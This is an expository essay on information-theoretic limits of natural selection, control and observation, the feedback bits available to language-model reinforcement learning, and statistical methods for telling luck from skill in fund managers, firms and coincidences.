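- D(X) compares whole populations, described by how common each genotype is.
- D(G) compares the genotypes of single organisms drawn at random.
- D(Z) compares their phenotypes, or any particular trait.

The three always satisfy

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z)

Drawing one organism from a population, or reading one trait from a genotype, can reduce the difference between the two sets of reruns but can't increase it. For example, suppose selection makes a good allele present 90% of the time instead of 50%. The difference between genotypes is then 0.53 bits, as with the bent coin. If the trait reflects the allele correctly 90% of the time, the desired trait appears 82% of the time and D(Z) is 0.32 bits.

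The genotype can also hold less information, D(G), than the population, D(X). Selection may make populations less diverse without changing which alleles are common on average, which raises D(X) but not D(G). When mutations are rare, populations have little diversity, so D(X) and D(G) are nearly equal.

### The limit on gain per generation

The price of selection in this framework is a cost C, which measures how unequally organisms reproduce:

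C = Σ x·w·log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genotype, and w is that genotype's fitness divided by the average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average number, C is 1 bit. For the three plants with 0, 1 and 2 offspring, C is 0.67 bits. C is also the KL divergence between the probability distributions for choosing a parent with and without selection.

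Hledík and colleagues proved that the population-level information grows by at most

k × N × (average C) bits per generation

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Like the proof for Dawkins's program, this one adds up the contributions of successive generations. His program selected one parent per round, while selection in a population of N picks N or 2N parents per generation, and each pick can contribute up to C on average.

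D(X) is the largest of the three quantities, so a population that starts without information can never have more information at the other two levels than the limit accumulated over the generations. With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents and a cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and some was later reversed.

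### Why weak selection is cheaper per bit

A single copy of a new allele in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of taking over by luck. Selection could make its success certain by letting only the carrier reproduce. That supplies log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but C is also 6.64 bits, so selection supplies one bit per unit of C, compared with the general limit of 100. Selection that only slightly raises the allele's chance of taking over supplies nearly 100 bits per unit of C, but only a small fraction of a bit per allele.

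Most of the deaths and lost reproduction under strong selection only make the allele spread much faster than it would by chance. That speed doesn't affect which allele the population ends up with.

The same holds for upkeep. For a site with two alleles, strong selection maintains about (ln 2)/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. This is the old rule of one mutation, one death. Weak selection maintains up to

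N / (μ(1 + 4Nμ)) bits per unit of cost

Hledík and colleagues checked this with a simulated population of 40 organisms, each with 1,000 sites and free recombination. Every good allele raised fitness by 1%, and the mutation rate was 1 in 2,000. Once the population settled, each site carried 0.088 bits, which corresponds to having the good allele about 67% of the time. Together, the sites held 88 bits, maintained by 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. That is around 71,000 bits held for each bit of selection per generation, compared with about 1,400 under strong selection.

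This simulation is also a counterexample to one of Worden's objections. He argued that if fitness is a count of good sites, it has only about G possible values and so can convey only log₂ G bits about the phenotype. The trait in the simulation has 1,001 possible values, which would limit selection to about 10 bits. Yet selection supplied 88 bits, because a count near 670 would almost never occur without selection.

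The advantage shrinks when overall selection becomes too strong. In a larger simulation with 10,000 sites, once C reached about 0.1, the spread of good alleles depended increasingly on which other alleles they happened to be inherited with, and the population maintained less information than it would have if the sites had evolved separately. Without recombination, it maintained less at every value of C. The older, stricter limits on how much information selection can maintain therefore still matter for organisms that don't recombine.

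### What the earlier figures measured

| Estimate | What it counts | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Surprisal of the alleles that replaced others | 0.29 bits per generation | A load of 0.199; the better allele is sure to win |
| Worden | Narrowing of observable traits in a species | At most log₂(N/2) bits per generation, for N offspring per couple | A genotype's chance of reproducing doesn't depend on its rivals |
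| MacKay | Good sites | Of order √G per generation | Effects add up; recombination; the worse half dies |
| Watkins | Messages that one genome can store | Of order 1/u² bits in total | As for MacKay, with a large population |
| Hledík and colleagues | KL divergence from neutral evolution | At most kNC bits per generation | Selection may take any form |

(The description of Worden's assumption is MacKay's. Worden calls it a red herring.)

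According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they used deterministic models, in which the fitter type always wins. When chance is included, selection can slightly influence thousands of sites at once without determining any of them. Hledík and colleagues describe their limit as N times faster than the early ones, but the limits aren't quite comparable, because Kimura measured selection by load, and C is usually much smaller. For example, an allele with a 1% advantage and a frequency of 10% causes a load of 0.013 bits per generation but a C of only 0.0000065. In a population of 10,000, the new limit is then 0.065 bits, about five times the old one.

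Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025), in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, study molecules that copy themselves in a pond-like reactor where conditions change from day to day. Each kind of day favours a different molecule, and the day's output falls in proportion to the surprisal of that molecule's share of the mixture at dawn. If there are two equally likely kinds of day, an even mixture loses one bit's worth of output every day. A mixture that still reflects yesterday's conditions can recover some of that loss if those conditions help predict today's. The theory converts bits of information about the environment into output, but it doesn't limit how many bits selection can write into a genome.

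### Counting the bits in a real genome

An obvious way to measure the information in a real genome is to count the bases where a change would reduce fitness and assign 2 bits to each. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) note that at least 7% of the human genome appears to be under this kind of selection. By this count, the genome holds at least 49 megabytes, about twice Yudkowsky's limit.

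Counting bases to measure the information selection supplies can fail badly when genes interact. In an extreme version of a standard model, changing any base alters the effect of every other base, so each genotype's fitness is in effect drawn at random. A genome of 5 million bases then improves through only about 17 mutations before any single-base change would make it worse. Counting bases would credit selection with 10 million bits, although almost the entire sequence is still the random one it started with. Reaching such a peak is worth only about 24 bits, because a random genotype has about a 1 in 15 million chance of being fitter than all 15 million of its one-step neighbours.

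Peck and Waxman propose measuring "reproductive information" instead. Someone who knows how fit each type of organism would be in a certain place is still unsure which type lives there. Reproductive information is how much this uncertainty falls when they also account for natural selection. It can be calculated from observable traits as well as genes, and for groups as well as individuals.

The count of selected bases could overestimate or underestimate the information in the human genome. Hledík and colleagues point out that regions under detectable selection probably hold less than 2 bits per base, since other sequences would often work just as well. Regions without detectable selection might together hold a lot of information, spread over many sites that each affect a trait very slightly.

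## Steering with knowledge instead of filtering

Natural selection can favour a variant only after it has appeared. Someone who wants ten coins to show heads can look at each coin and turn over the tails, instead of throwing all ten until they all land heads, which would take 1,024 throws on average. The result has an optimisation power of 10 bits either way, since only one in 1,024 random arrangements is all heads.

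Ten glances can replace a thousand throws because each glance shows whether to turn one coin over, which is a full bit of information. Somebody who throws all ten coins and only checks whether they all show heads gains just 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Looking isn't necessary if the available actions work without it. For example, if the coins were magnetic and a magnet under the table pulled every tails side down, one could switch it on blindfolded. How much looking adds therefore depends on what the actions can achieve without it.

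### A limit on what observation adds

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a paper from 2000, measure control by how far it lowers the entropy of a system, which means how much more predictable it makes the system's state. They proved that

entropy removed ≤ the most any action can remove blindly + information about the system

The last term is the mutual information between the system and whatever sets the action. This is the average number of bits by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the system.

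Take a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, so that its entropy is 1 bit.

| Available actions | Sensor | Information | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it or flip it | None | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Leave it or flip it | Always right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Leave it or flip it | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Force it on | None | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Flipping a switch whose position is unknown leaves the position unknown, so the first pair of actions achieves nothing without a sensor. Forcing the switch on works from either position, so it needs no sensor.

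A controller can also waste information. Suppose the switch is already on 90% of the time and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. Each reading carries 0.21 bits of information about the switch, but a controller that flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "off" still leaves it on 90% of the time. After an "off" reading, the switch is equally likely to be on or off, so flipping it turns it off as often as it turns it on.

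Touchette and Lloyd prove the limit in three steps in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. First, a reading worth I bits reduces the average uncertainty about the system by I bits. Second, the controller then acts blindly on the remaining uncertainty, so it can't remove more than the best blind action could. Third, someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does.

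The limit is most demanding for systems that become less predictable when left alone. Suppose any error in the tilt of a balanced stick doubles every third of a second, and the available corrections can shift the error but not shrink it. Uncertainty then grows by one bit every third of a second, so keeping the stick up takes at least one new bit of information in that time. Touchette and Lloyd derive the same kind of requirement for a chaotic equation. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for repeated corrections, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the approach to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

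Predictable results are not necessarily good. A sensor that is always wrong turns the switch off every time, which also removes 1 bit of entropy.

### The fifty-bit password

In 2023 Wentworth asked whether a similar limit holds for optimisation, so that observing k more bits of its surroundings gives an agent at most k more bits of control. He measured control by how much somebody who sees only the outcome could learn about the agent's goal. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of control. Somebody who can flip the fair switch but can't see it has 0 bits, because it ends up on half the time whatever they do. If they can see it, they have 1 bit.

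One counterexample from the discussion is a machine that prints any million-bit message the sender chooses if the sender enters the right 50-bit password, and prints only zeros otherwise. A sender who has to guess the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of getting it right, and so controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while a sender who knows it controls a million bits. Observing the password's 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of control, and the gain grows without limit as the message gets longer.

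This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because entropy and control are different quantities. A sender with a particular message in mind can predict the printout almost perfectly even without the password, since it will almost certainly be zeros. So there is hardly any entropy to remove.

| What one counts | Without the password | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the printout | a billionth of a bit | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
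| Entropy of the printout, given the intended message | almost 0 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Surprisal of the intended message getting through | 50 bits | 0 | 50 bits |

A harder test is a machine that stores a million random bits and lets the user erase them with the right password. Here, 50 bits of information remove a million bits of entropy. The theorem still holds because its blind term covers every possible starting distribution, as Touchette and Lloyd explain in the longer paper. In one of those distributions the password is always the same, so a blind user could enter it and erase everything. The blind term is therefore already a million bits, since the erasing action is built into the machine and the password only makes it usable.

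The last row of the table points to a limit that does hold for observation. One participant in the discussion noted that an agent who can't observe something can always guess it. If there are 2^k possible observations, a blind agent can pick one at random and act as if it were true. The guess is right one time in 2^k, so the blind agent succeeds at least 1/2^k as often as an informed one. Observing k bits can therefore raise the chance of success by at most a factor of 2^k over the best blind strategy, and the password reaches this limit exactly. Choosing among 2^k random draws has the same limit, so a 10-bit observation can replace roughly a thousand trials.

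### What the leverage costs

The forum writer dr s (2023) asked what an agent needs besides the password in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*. The essay models the whole world as a tape of bits that changes by a fixed series of reversible operations. The simplest lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. If each operation acts on three bits, the lock takes three steps and uses up two extra bits, which dr s calls fuel. These must start as a 0 and a 1, and they look random afterwards. If the world's basic operation acts on four bits, the lock takes one step and no fuel, so the steps and fuel needed per bit of control depend on what that basic operation is.

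The agent also has to know how the lock works. On a tape of a billion bits, specifying a position takes 30 bits, and each swap in the four-bit version involves four positions. Listing a million swaps one by one therefore takes 120 million bits, far more bits than the lock controls. But if the positions are consecutive, the agent only needs to know where each series starts and how long it is, which takes about 140 bits.

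Regularities in nature similarly reduce the number of bits needed. One example from the discussion of Wentworth's question is the Haber process for making ammonia. Knowing which catalyst to use takes few bits and lets people make enormous amounts of fertiliser. In reply, dr s said that this is knowledge of laws, and that the experiments behind it involved many more bits.

Gaps in that knowledge add up over time. If the agent doesn't know a fraction u of the operations on an N-bit tape, the number of bits it can still rely on falls roughly as e^(−ut/N), where t is the number of operations. With a billion bits and 1% of the operations unknown, the agent loses half of its knowledge after about 70 billion operations.

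One reader objected that the password to a rich player's account in an online game is worth little to someone who knows nothing about the game. dr s agreed that this earlier knowledge also counts and that, when uncompressed, it always exceeds the control gained, but doubted that this holds as a theorem once regularities allow the knowledge to be compressed. In the model, this kind of leverage requires a world that already contains a suitable lock.

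### Are bits lost over a distance?

Wentworth has also argued that optimisation can't increase on its way to a distant target. He measures it in bits, as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the agent and a reference distribution. If everything between the agent's outputs and the target works the same way in both cases, no step can increase the divergence, so the target receives at most as many bits as the agent's direct outputs contain. Hledík and colleagues' inequality for populations, genotypes and traits has the same basis.

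A reader tested the idea on an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player can send 36 million bits in an hour, so random inputs must have at least a one in 2^36,000,000 chance of producing any outcome the player can reliably bring about in that time.

Others objected to the reference distribution. When the player leaves the room, the game receives no input, not random key presses. Relative to a no-input baseline, a single key press has an infinite KL divergence, so the limit excludes nothing. With random inputs the limit is meaningful, but one critic found it trivial because any particular series of key presses already had that chance of occurring. A reviewer added that the result is a known version of the second law of thermodynamics, and wondered why a distribution that shifts without becoming narrower should count as optimised. Wentworth left the choice of reference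 open, and the inequality holds for any reference.

Another reader suggested sending a few lines of code that start a superintelligent AI, which would then transform the world. Wentworth agreed that a few bits could have such an effect, but replied that the sender would need more bits to choose what the AI aims for.

The inequality needs a correction for agents that observe their surroundings. Somebody who can see the fair switch flips it half the time, just as a person acting on coin tosses would, so the flips on their own contain 0 bits of optimisation. Yet the switch always ends up on, which is 1 bit. That bit comes from the match between the flips and the switch's position, so one has to count actions and observations together:

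bits on the outcome ≤ bits in the actions + information about the surroundings

If random typing is the reference, the password machine prints a particular message once in 2^1,000,050 attempts. A sender who knows the password achieves all 1,000,050 bits, a million by choosing the message and 50 by matching the password. By this measure, 50 bits of observation add exactly 50 bits to the result.

### How much a learner gets from pass or fail

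A learner often finds out only whether an attempt at a task passed or failed. That result carries 1 bit on average if passing and failing are equally likely, and less if they aren't.

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

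By contrast, someone who is told which of 1,000 equally likely answers is right gets all 10 bits at once. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests this kind of gap with 60 training runs in which a program must memorise a random number, and reports that the prediction holds.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample* (2025), applies the calculation to language models. In pre-training, a model predicts each next token of existing text and then sees the correct one. In reinforcement learning, it typically writes a long attempt, and a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Patel assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Improving from one success in 100,000 to one in 10 would then take four stages of equal computation, and in the first three, each pass-or-fail result provides less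 than a tenth of a bit. He concludes that reinforcement learning needs tasks the model already passes fairly often, and suggests that playing against an equally good opponent works well because it keeps the success rate near one half.

He also says that verdicts supply more information than correct answers once the pass rate exceeds 50%. That can't be right if both are averaged in the same way. Anyone who learns the correct answer can also tell whether their own guess was right, so the answer never supplies less information than the verdict.

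### Scarce bits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a verdict of success or failure gives a model at most one bit, so longer attempts yield less information per token. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. For reinforcement learning, he assumes attempts of between 10,000 and a million tokens, which give less than 0.0001 bits per token at the short end and less than 0.000001 at the long end. Both are at least 30,000 times less than in pre-training. Ord stresses that these figures are ceilings and that information varies in value. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board contains many bits but is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant. Scoring partial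 success could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning.

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this. The company's researchers trained a model of 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. When they instead froze the model and trained only an add-on with 3 million parameters, it reached the same accuracy as training the whole model, within the noise. This fits the estimate but is a weak test of it, since 3 million parameters could probably store several times 320,000 bits.

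Even 320,000 bits is probably too high. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, finds that the information from a group of K attempts at the same question grows only as the logarithm of K. If a question has one right answer, 32 attempts produce at most 32 different answers, and either one of them is right or none is. That makes at most 33 possibilities, or about 5 bits per question and about 50,000 bits for the whole run.

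Reinforcement learning has improved models a great deal, which seems hard to reconcile with how few bits it supplies. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that these bits are enough because they all concern the task. Pre-training supplies far more bits, but most of them help to predict incidental words and act as noise when the goal is to succeed at the task. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, reports that ten rounds of reinforcement learning often bring strong gains. Ten rounds of training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, would have supplied 5,120 verdicts.

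The essay's main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than reinforcement learning, although by a count of bits per token it should work much better. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no new information about the task except that the attempt passed. Both methods get their outside information from the same verdicts, and imitation ignores the failures. The comparison therefore shows that how a method uses its bits matters, but it doesn't show that thousands of extra bits did any harm.

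Ord and the 2026 essay both expect reinforcement learning to improve models unevenly. Ord suspects that the shortage of information will prevent models from gaining the kind of broad abilities that pre-training gave them. The essay attributes the unevenness to the choice of tasks, and argues that pre-training seems to generalise further only because its text covers so much. On the essay's account, a wider range of tasks should produce broader improvement even at one bit per attempt, whereas Ord's account implies that broad improvement should require more and more compute as attempts get longer. Neither gives an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

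They agree that verdicts carry few bits, and the essay accepts Patel's point that a model must already succeed now and then. A model that solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts needs a shift of only 6.6 bits per answer to solve it every time. A single change of habit, such as checking its work, might produce that shift on thousands of problems. Learning a language from verdicts alone would take vastly more bits than any such training run supplies.

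Richer feedback can also help make up for the shortage of information. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) adds written criticism of earlier failures to the usual score, and reports that training took less than half as many steps. It attributes the reduction to the extra information in the criticism, but it assumes the criticism adds information and doesn't measure how many bits.

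## When ordinary variation is enough

A filter or a well-informed agent can bring about an improbable outcome, but so can a large number of tries. To see whether tries alone would have been enough, multiply the baseline probability of an outcome at least this extreme by the number of chances it had:

expected cases = number of chances × probability per chance

If an outcome's probability multiplied by the number of chances is near or above one, the existence of a case somewhere needs no special cause. On a normally distributed trait, one person in 3.5 million is more than 5 standard deviations above the mean, so about 2,350 of the 8.2 billion people now alive would be that far above it. This outcome has a surprisal of 21.7 bits, and 8.2 billion chances are enough to account for 32.9 bits.

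When the chances are independent and each is small, the probability of at least one case is 1 − e^(−expected cases).

| Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

*The power of selection* notes that when chances are not independent, an expected number of one can come from a small chance of many cases at once. Suppose 10,000 fund managers each have even odds of beating the market each year, but they all copy one of 20 strategies. On average, about ten of them will beat the market ten years running, just as if they had worked independently. But the chance that anyone does is only about 2%, and when it happens, some 500 managers do it together. The expected number is still an upper limit on the chance of seeing any case, so a product of 0.001 rules out luck equally well whether or not the chances are independent.

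### Someone, or this person

If the 10,000 managers do work independently, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten years in a row, and somebody almost certainly will. A client who named one manager before the first year and then watched that manager win every time has seen something much more surprising. Both records have a surprisal of 10 bits, but the industry's 10,000 chances to produce such a record can account for 13.3 bits, and the client's manager had only one chance.

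Many real cases fall in between. Suppose an adviser recommends a manager who has already won six years in a row, and the manager then wins four more. By luck alone, about 156 of the 10,000 managers would have won in all of the first six years, and the adviser could have found one by looking up past results. Only the last four years are a fair test of the recommendation. The chance of winning all four by luck is 1 in 16, which is 4 bits.

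Choosing the period after seeing the results also makes a long winning run easier to find. Over a 30-year career, a manager with even odds each year has about a 1 in 93 chance of winning at least ten years in a row. About 107 of the 10,000 managers would have such a run to advertise, compared with about ten if all of them had to report the same decade.

### Chances that are easy to miss

Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, quotes the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller on a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The *New York Times* reported the odds as 1 in 17 trillion, which is the chance that a person who buys exactly one ticket in each of two lotteries wins both. But she had bought more than one ticket, and the newspaper would have written the same story about any other double winner. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe of Purdue University calculated that the chance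 of a double winner somewhere in the United States is better than even over seven years, and better than 1 in 30 over four months, the time between her two wins. Counting the other players reduces the surprisal from 44 bits to less than 5.

(The two Purdue figures fit the formula above. Seven years contain 21 periods of four months, and 21 × 1/30 gives 0.7 expected cases, or a 50% chance of at least one.)

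Diaconis and Mosteller call this the law of truly large numbers: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." If something happens to one person in a million each day, it happens 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people, and over 90,000 times a year. People remember these cases and forget the uneventful days, which makes coincidences seem even more frequent than they are.

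Chances also multiply when a striking result can come from any pair. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, each with a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so the expected number of matches is 0.69 and a match is about as likely as not. If birthdays a day apart also count, 14 people are enough for about the same chance. Someone who decides to count these near matches only after seeing the dates has tripled the number of chances without noticing.

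A lottery number that matches the date is another example. On a page at the University of Hawaii, a mathematician who had given a reporter an estimate for this works through the odds. If a lottery draws a three-digit number once a day and every date can be read as three digits, the chance of at least one match in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or 31%. Leaving out the 65 dates that need four digits, such as October 11, lowers it to 26%. He then learned that New York holds this draw twice a day, which brings it back up to about 45%. (The newspaper had turned his "once in three years" into three times a year.)

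In research, the extra chances often come from running many analyses. If someone tests 100 mutual funds and calls a fund skilled when luck would produce its record only 5% of the time, about five funds will pass even if none is skilled. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each fund then needs a record that luck would produce only 1 time in 2,000, which raises the requirement from 4.3 bits to 11. This works only if the researcher counts every test, including those abandoned halfway.

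Failures can also disappear from the data before anyone analyses them. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) describes how fund companies give new funds some starting money and open them to the public only if the early returns look attractive. The database then includes early returns only for the funds that opened. To limit this bias, Fama and French left out each fund until it had reached $5 million in assets. They also left out the years before 1984, when about 15% of funds reported only annual returns. Those funds had returned 5.29 percentage points a year less than the funds that reported monthly, so a study of monthly returns would have missed many of the poor performers.

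### Fund managers

Fama and French wanted to know how good the best funds would look if luck were the only difference between them. For each of 3,156 actively managed US share funds, they used monthly returns from January 1984 to September 2006 to calculate alpha, the average return beyond what a passive mix of investments with similar risks would have earned. They divided each alpha by its standard error, because a fund with a short or erratic record can have a high alpha by luck.

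To build the baseline, they subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns, so that every fund had a true alpha of zero. They then drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the data, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's results. They used the same random months for every fund, which preserved the tendency of funds to rise and fall together. They repeated this 10,000 times.

| Alpha divided by its standard error | Luck only | Actual, after costs | Actual, before costs |
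|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

By luck alone, about 32 of the 3,156 funds would score above 2.45, which would look impressive for a fund chosen in advance. The real 99th percentile after costs is almost exactly the same. But the "luck only" column is a demanding comparison, because it assumes a true alpha of zero after costs, meaning every manager is good enough to earn back what the fund charges. Most of the real funds fell well short of that.

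Before costs, the actual results are more spread out at both ends than luck alone would make them, so some managers seem to add value and others to destroy it. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the simulated 95th percentile was at least as high as the actual one in about 8% of the simulations. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before costs have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which would put about one fund in 44 more than 2.5 points above its benchmark. The average fund's expenses were around 1.3 points a year, so most managers with above-average skill would still not have covered them.

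Kosowski and colleagues had used a similar method in 2006 and concluded that a substantial number of funds do beat the market after costs. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial fund industries where they knew which funds had skill. When no fund had skill, the 2006 method, applied to the 99th percentile of funds with at least five years of data, gave false alarms 32% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It resamples each fund's months separately, so it doesn't account for the luck that funds share, which probably explains much of the error.

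Fama and French's method had the opposite problem. It kept funds with as few as eight months of data, and the resampling sometimes gave a fund fewer months than it really had. Very short records produce extreme scores by chance, so the simulated funds set too high a standard for the real ones. In one trial, Harvey and Liu gave 143 of 2,876 funds skill worth an average of 1.55 points a year after costs. At the same 5% setting, the method detected skill less than 5% of the time, which is no higher than the false-alarm rate that setting allows. When they kept only funds with at least five years of data, the detection rate still rose to no more than about 9%.

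Real skill of that size can therefore be nearly undetectable in 35 years of data. Even when luck is enough to explain the best records, some people may still be better than others. With their corrected methods, Harvey and Liu found evidence of skill somewhere between the two earlier studies.

### Companies that stay on top

Books about great companies usually start with firms that have done well for years and look for what they have in common. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a post on an economics blog, describes an early version of a study by Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed that asked whether such firms' success needs explaining. They tracked more than 20,000 companies from 1965 to 2005 and examined 865 with at least 11 years of data. After they adjusted for industry, size and other things managers can't control, 45 of the firms ranked in the top tenth at least five times.

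Whether 45 is a lot depends on how many years each firm had, because a longer record gives a firm more chances to have good years. If the rankings were random each year, about two of the 865 firms would make the top tenth at least five times in 11 years, and about 37 would in 20 years.

Profits tend to carry over from one year to the next, so a fresh lottery each year is also the wrong baseline. In such a lottery, a firm would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finishing in the top tenth five years in a row. But if a firm in the top tenth has a 50% chance of staying there the next year, the chance is 1 in 160. Among 20,000 firms, that raises the expected number of five-year streaks from 0.2 to 125, even though no firm has a lasting advantage.

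Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, used a baseline of this kind. They modelled each firm's percentile rank as a Markov chain, in which the odds for next year's rank depend only on this year's. They compared the model with US companies from 1965 to 2008, using return on assets and Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of its assets. More firms stayed on top than the model predicted, so chance does not explain all of them. But the model also produced enough lucky streaks to fool many observers, and the researchers recommend much stricter standards for choosing firms to study.

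The baseline may count some good management as luck. A well-run firm may stay on top because it is well run, but the model includes that tendency to stay on top in the odds it gives every firm, so an excellent firm may not beat the baseline. A firm that does beat it probably has some lasting advantage, though this could be a patent or a good location rather than its managers.

Polson and Scott (2012), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, treat the search for lasting success as thousands of simultaneous tests. They recommend a heavy-tailed prior, which assumes that most firms are close to average but a few may be exceptional. Under this prior, estimates of modest success shrink almost to the average, while an estimate of very large success shrinks little. If all the firms' records were equally reliable, a bell-shaped prior would shrink every estimate by the same proportion, and so would underrate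 the rare exceptional firm.

### When the top performers are not the best

One success can make the next one easier, for instance when a hit gives a musician more airtime. Take a group of equally able people who each start with a 1 in 2 chance of success. After that, a person's chance is the number of successes so far plus one, divided by the number of attempts so far plus two. After nine successes in a row, it has risen to 10/11. The probability of succeeding ten times out of ten is

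1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

In a group of 10,000, about 909 people would therefore have perfect records, compared with about ten if every attempt had even odds. An observer who assumed the usual odds of 1 in 1,024 would conclude that hundreds of them had a special talent.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that, because of noise and self-reinforcing success, the people with the very best results can be less able, on average, than those just below them.

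This can happen when luck matters more for some people than for others. Suppose half of managers run steady businesses and half run volatile ones. Ability has the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. A manager's result is ability plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the steady businesses and 3 in the volatile ones.

| Result | Share of managers who run steady businesses | Average ability |
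|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |

A result of 4 nearly always comes from a volatile business, so it mostly reflects luck. Average ability rises again at still higher results, but so slowly that it matches that of managers who scored 2 only at a result of about 8. Comparing managers within each kind of business remedies this, if one can tell the kinds apart.

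Repeated selection can go wrong in a similar way. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of the survivors first rises and eventually falls, even though skilled people take no more risks than others.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, apply the idea to forecasts and argue that correctly predicting a huge hit can be a sign of poor judgement. For example, a careful forecaster might predict a hit only on strong evidence and catch one hit in ten, while a reckless one might predict a hit for every fifth product at random and so catch one in five. If the two types are equally common, two out of three correct predictions of a hit come from reckless forecasters. The reckless forecasters' other predictions would reveal their poor judgement, because if only one product in 1,000 becomes a hit, 999 out of 1,000 of their predicted hits are wrong.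 But magazines interview the person who predicted the hit and seldom check the rest of the record.

### Tails that are heavier than assumed

The number of chances is often easier to get right than the probability, especially for extreme outcomes. The next table shows how many people in a group of 10,000 to expect more than 5 standard deviations above the mean, for the same distributions as the earlier table of cut-offs.

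| Distribution | Rarity | Expected in a group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.003 |
| Exponential | 1 in 403 | 25 |
| Power law | 1 in 198 | 50 |

One such person would seem almost impossible to somebody who assumed a normal distribution, but would be unremarkable in the other two cases. Smaller mistakes matter too. If the distribution is normal but its standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, cases beyond what was thought to be 5 standard deviations are almost ten times as common as expected.

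In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued that individual performance does not follow a bell curve. Across 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, they found that performance was much more skewed, with far more extreme performers than a bell curve predicts. In *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality* (2013), Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied that the measures may have caused the extreme skew. They think a measure can reveal the distribution of job performance only if, among other things, it combines many behaviours, covers the full range of performers and compares people in similar jobs.

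The dispute matters more for explaining a star's record than for deciding whether it is surprising. If someone has published 40 papers in a year, the baseline should be the actual distribution of papers per researcher, whatever the distribution of talent behind it. A bell curve fitted to the average researcher would make many prolific but unexceptional careers look impossible.

### Small shifts and large tails

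In a normal distribution, a small change in the mean or the spread has a large effect on how many cases fall far from the mean. A group can therefore contain far more extreme cases than the baseline predicts, even if its members are generally not very different from everyone else.

| Standard deviations above the ordinary mean | How much commoner if the mean is 0.5 higher | How much commoner if the spread is 10% larger |
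|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 4.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 7.3 times | 4.4 times |
| 5 | 11.9 times | 9.6 times |

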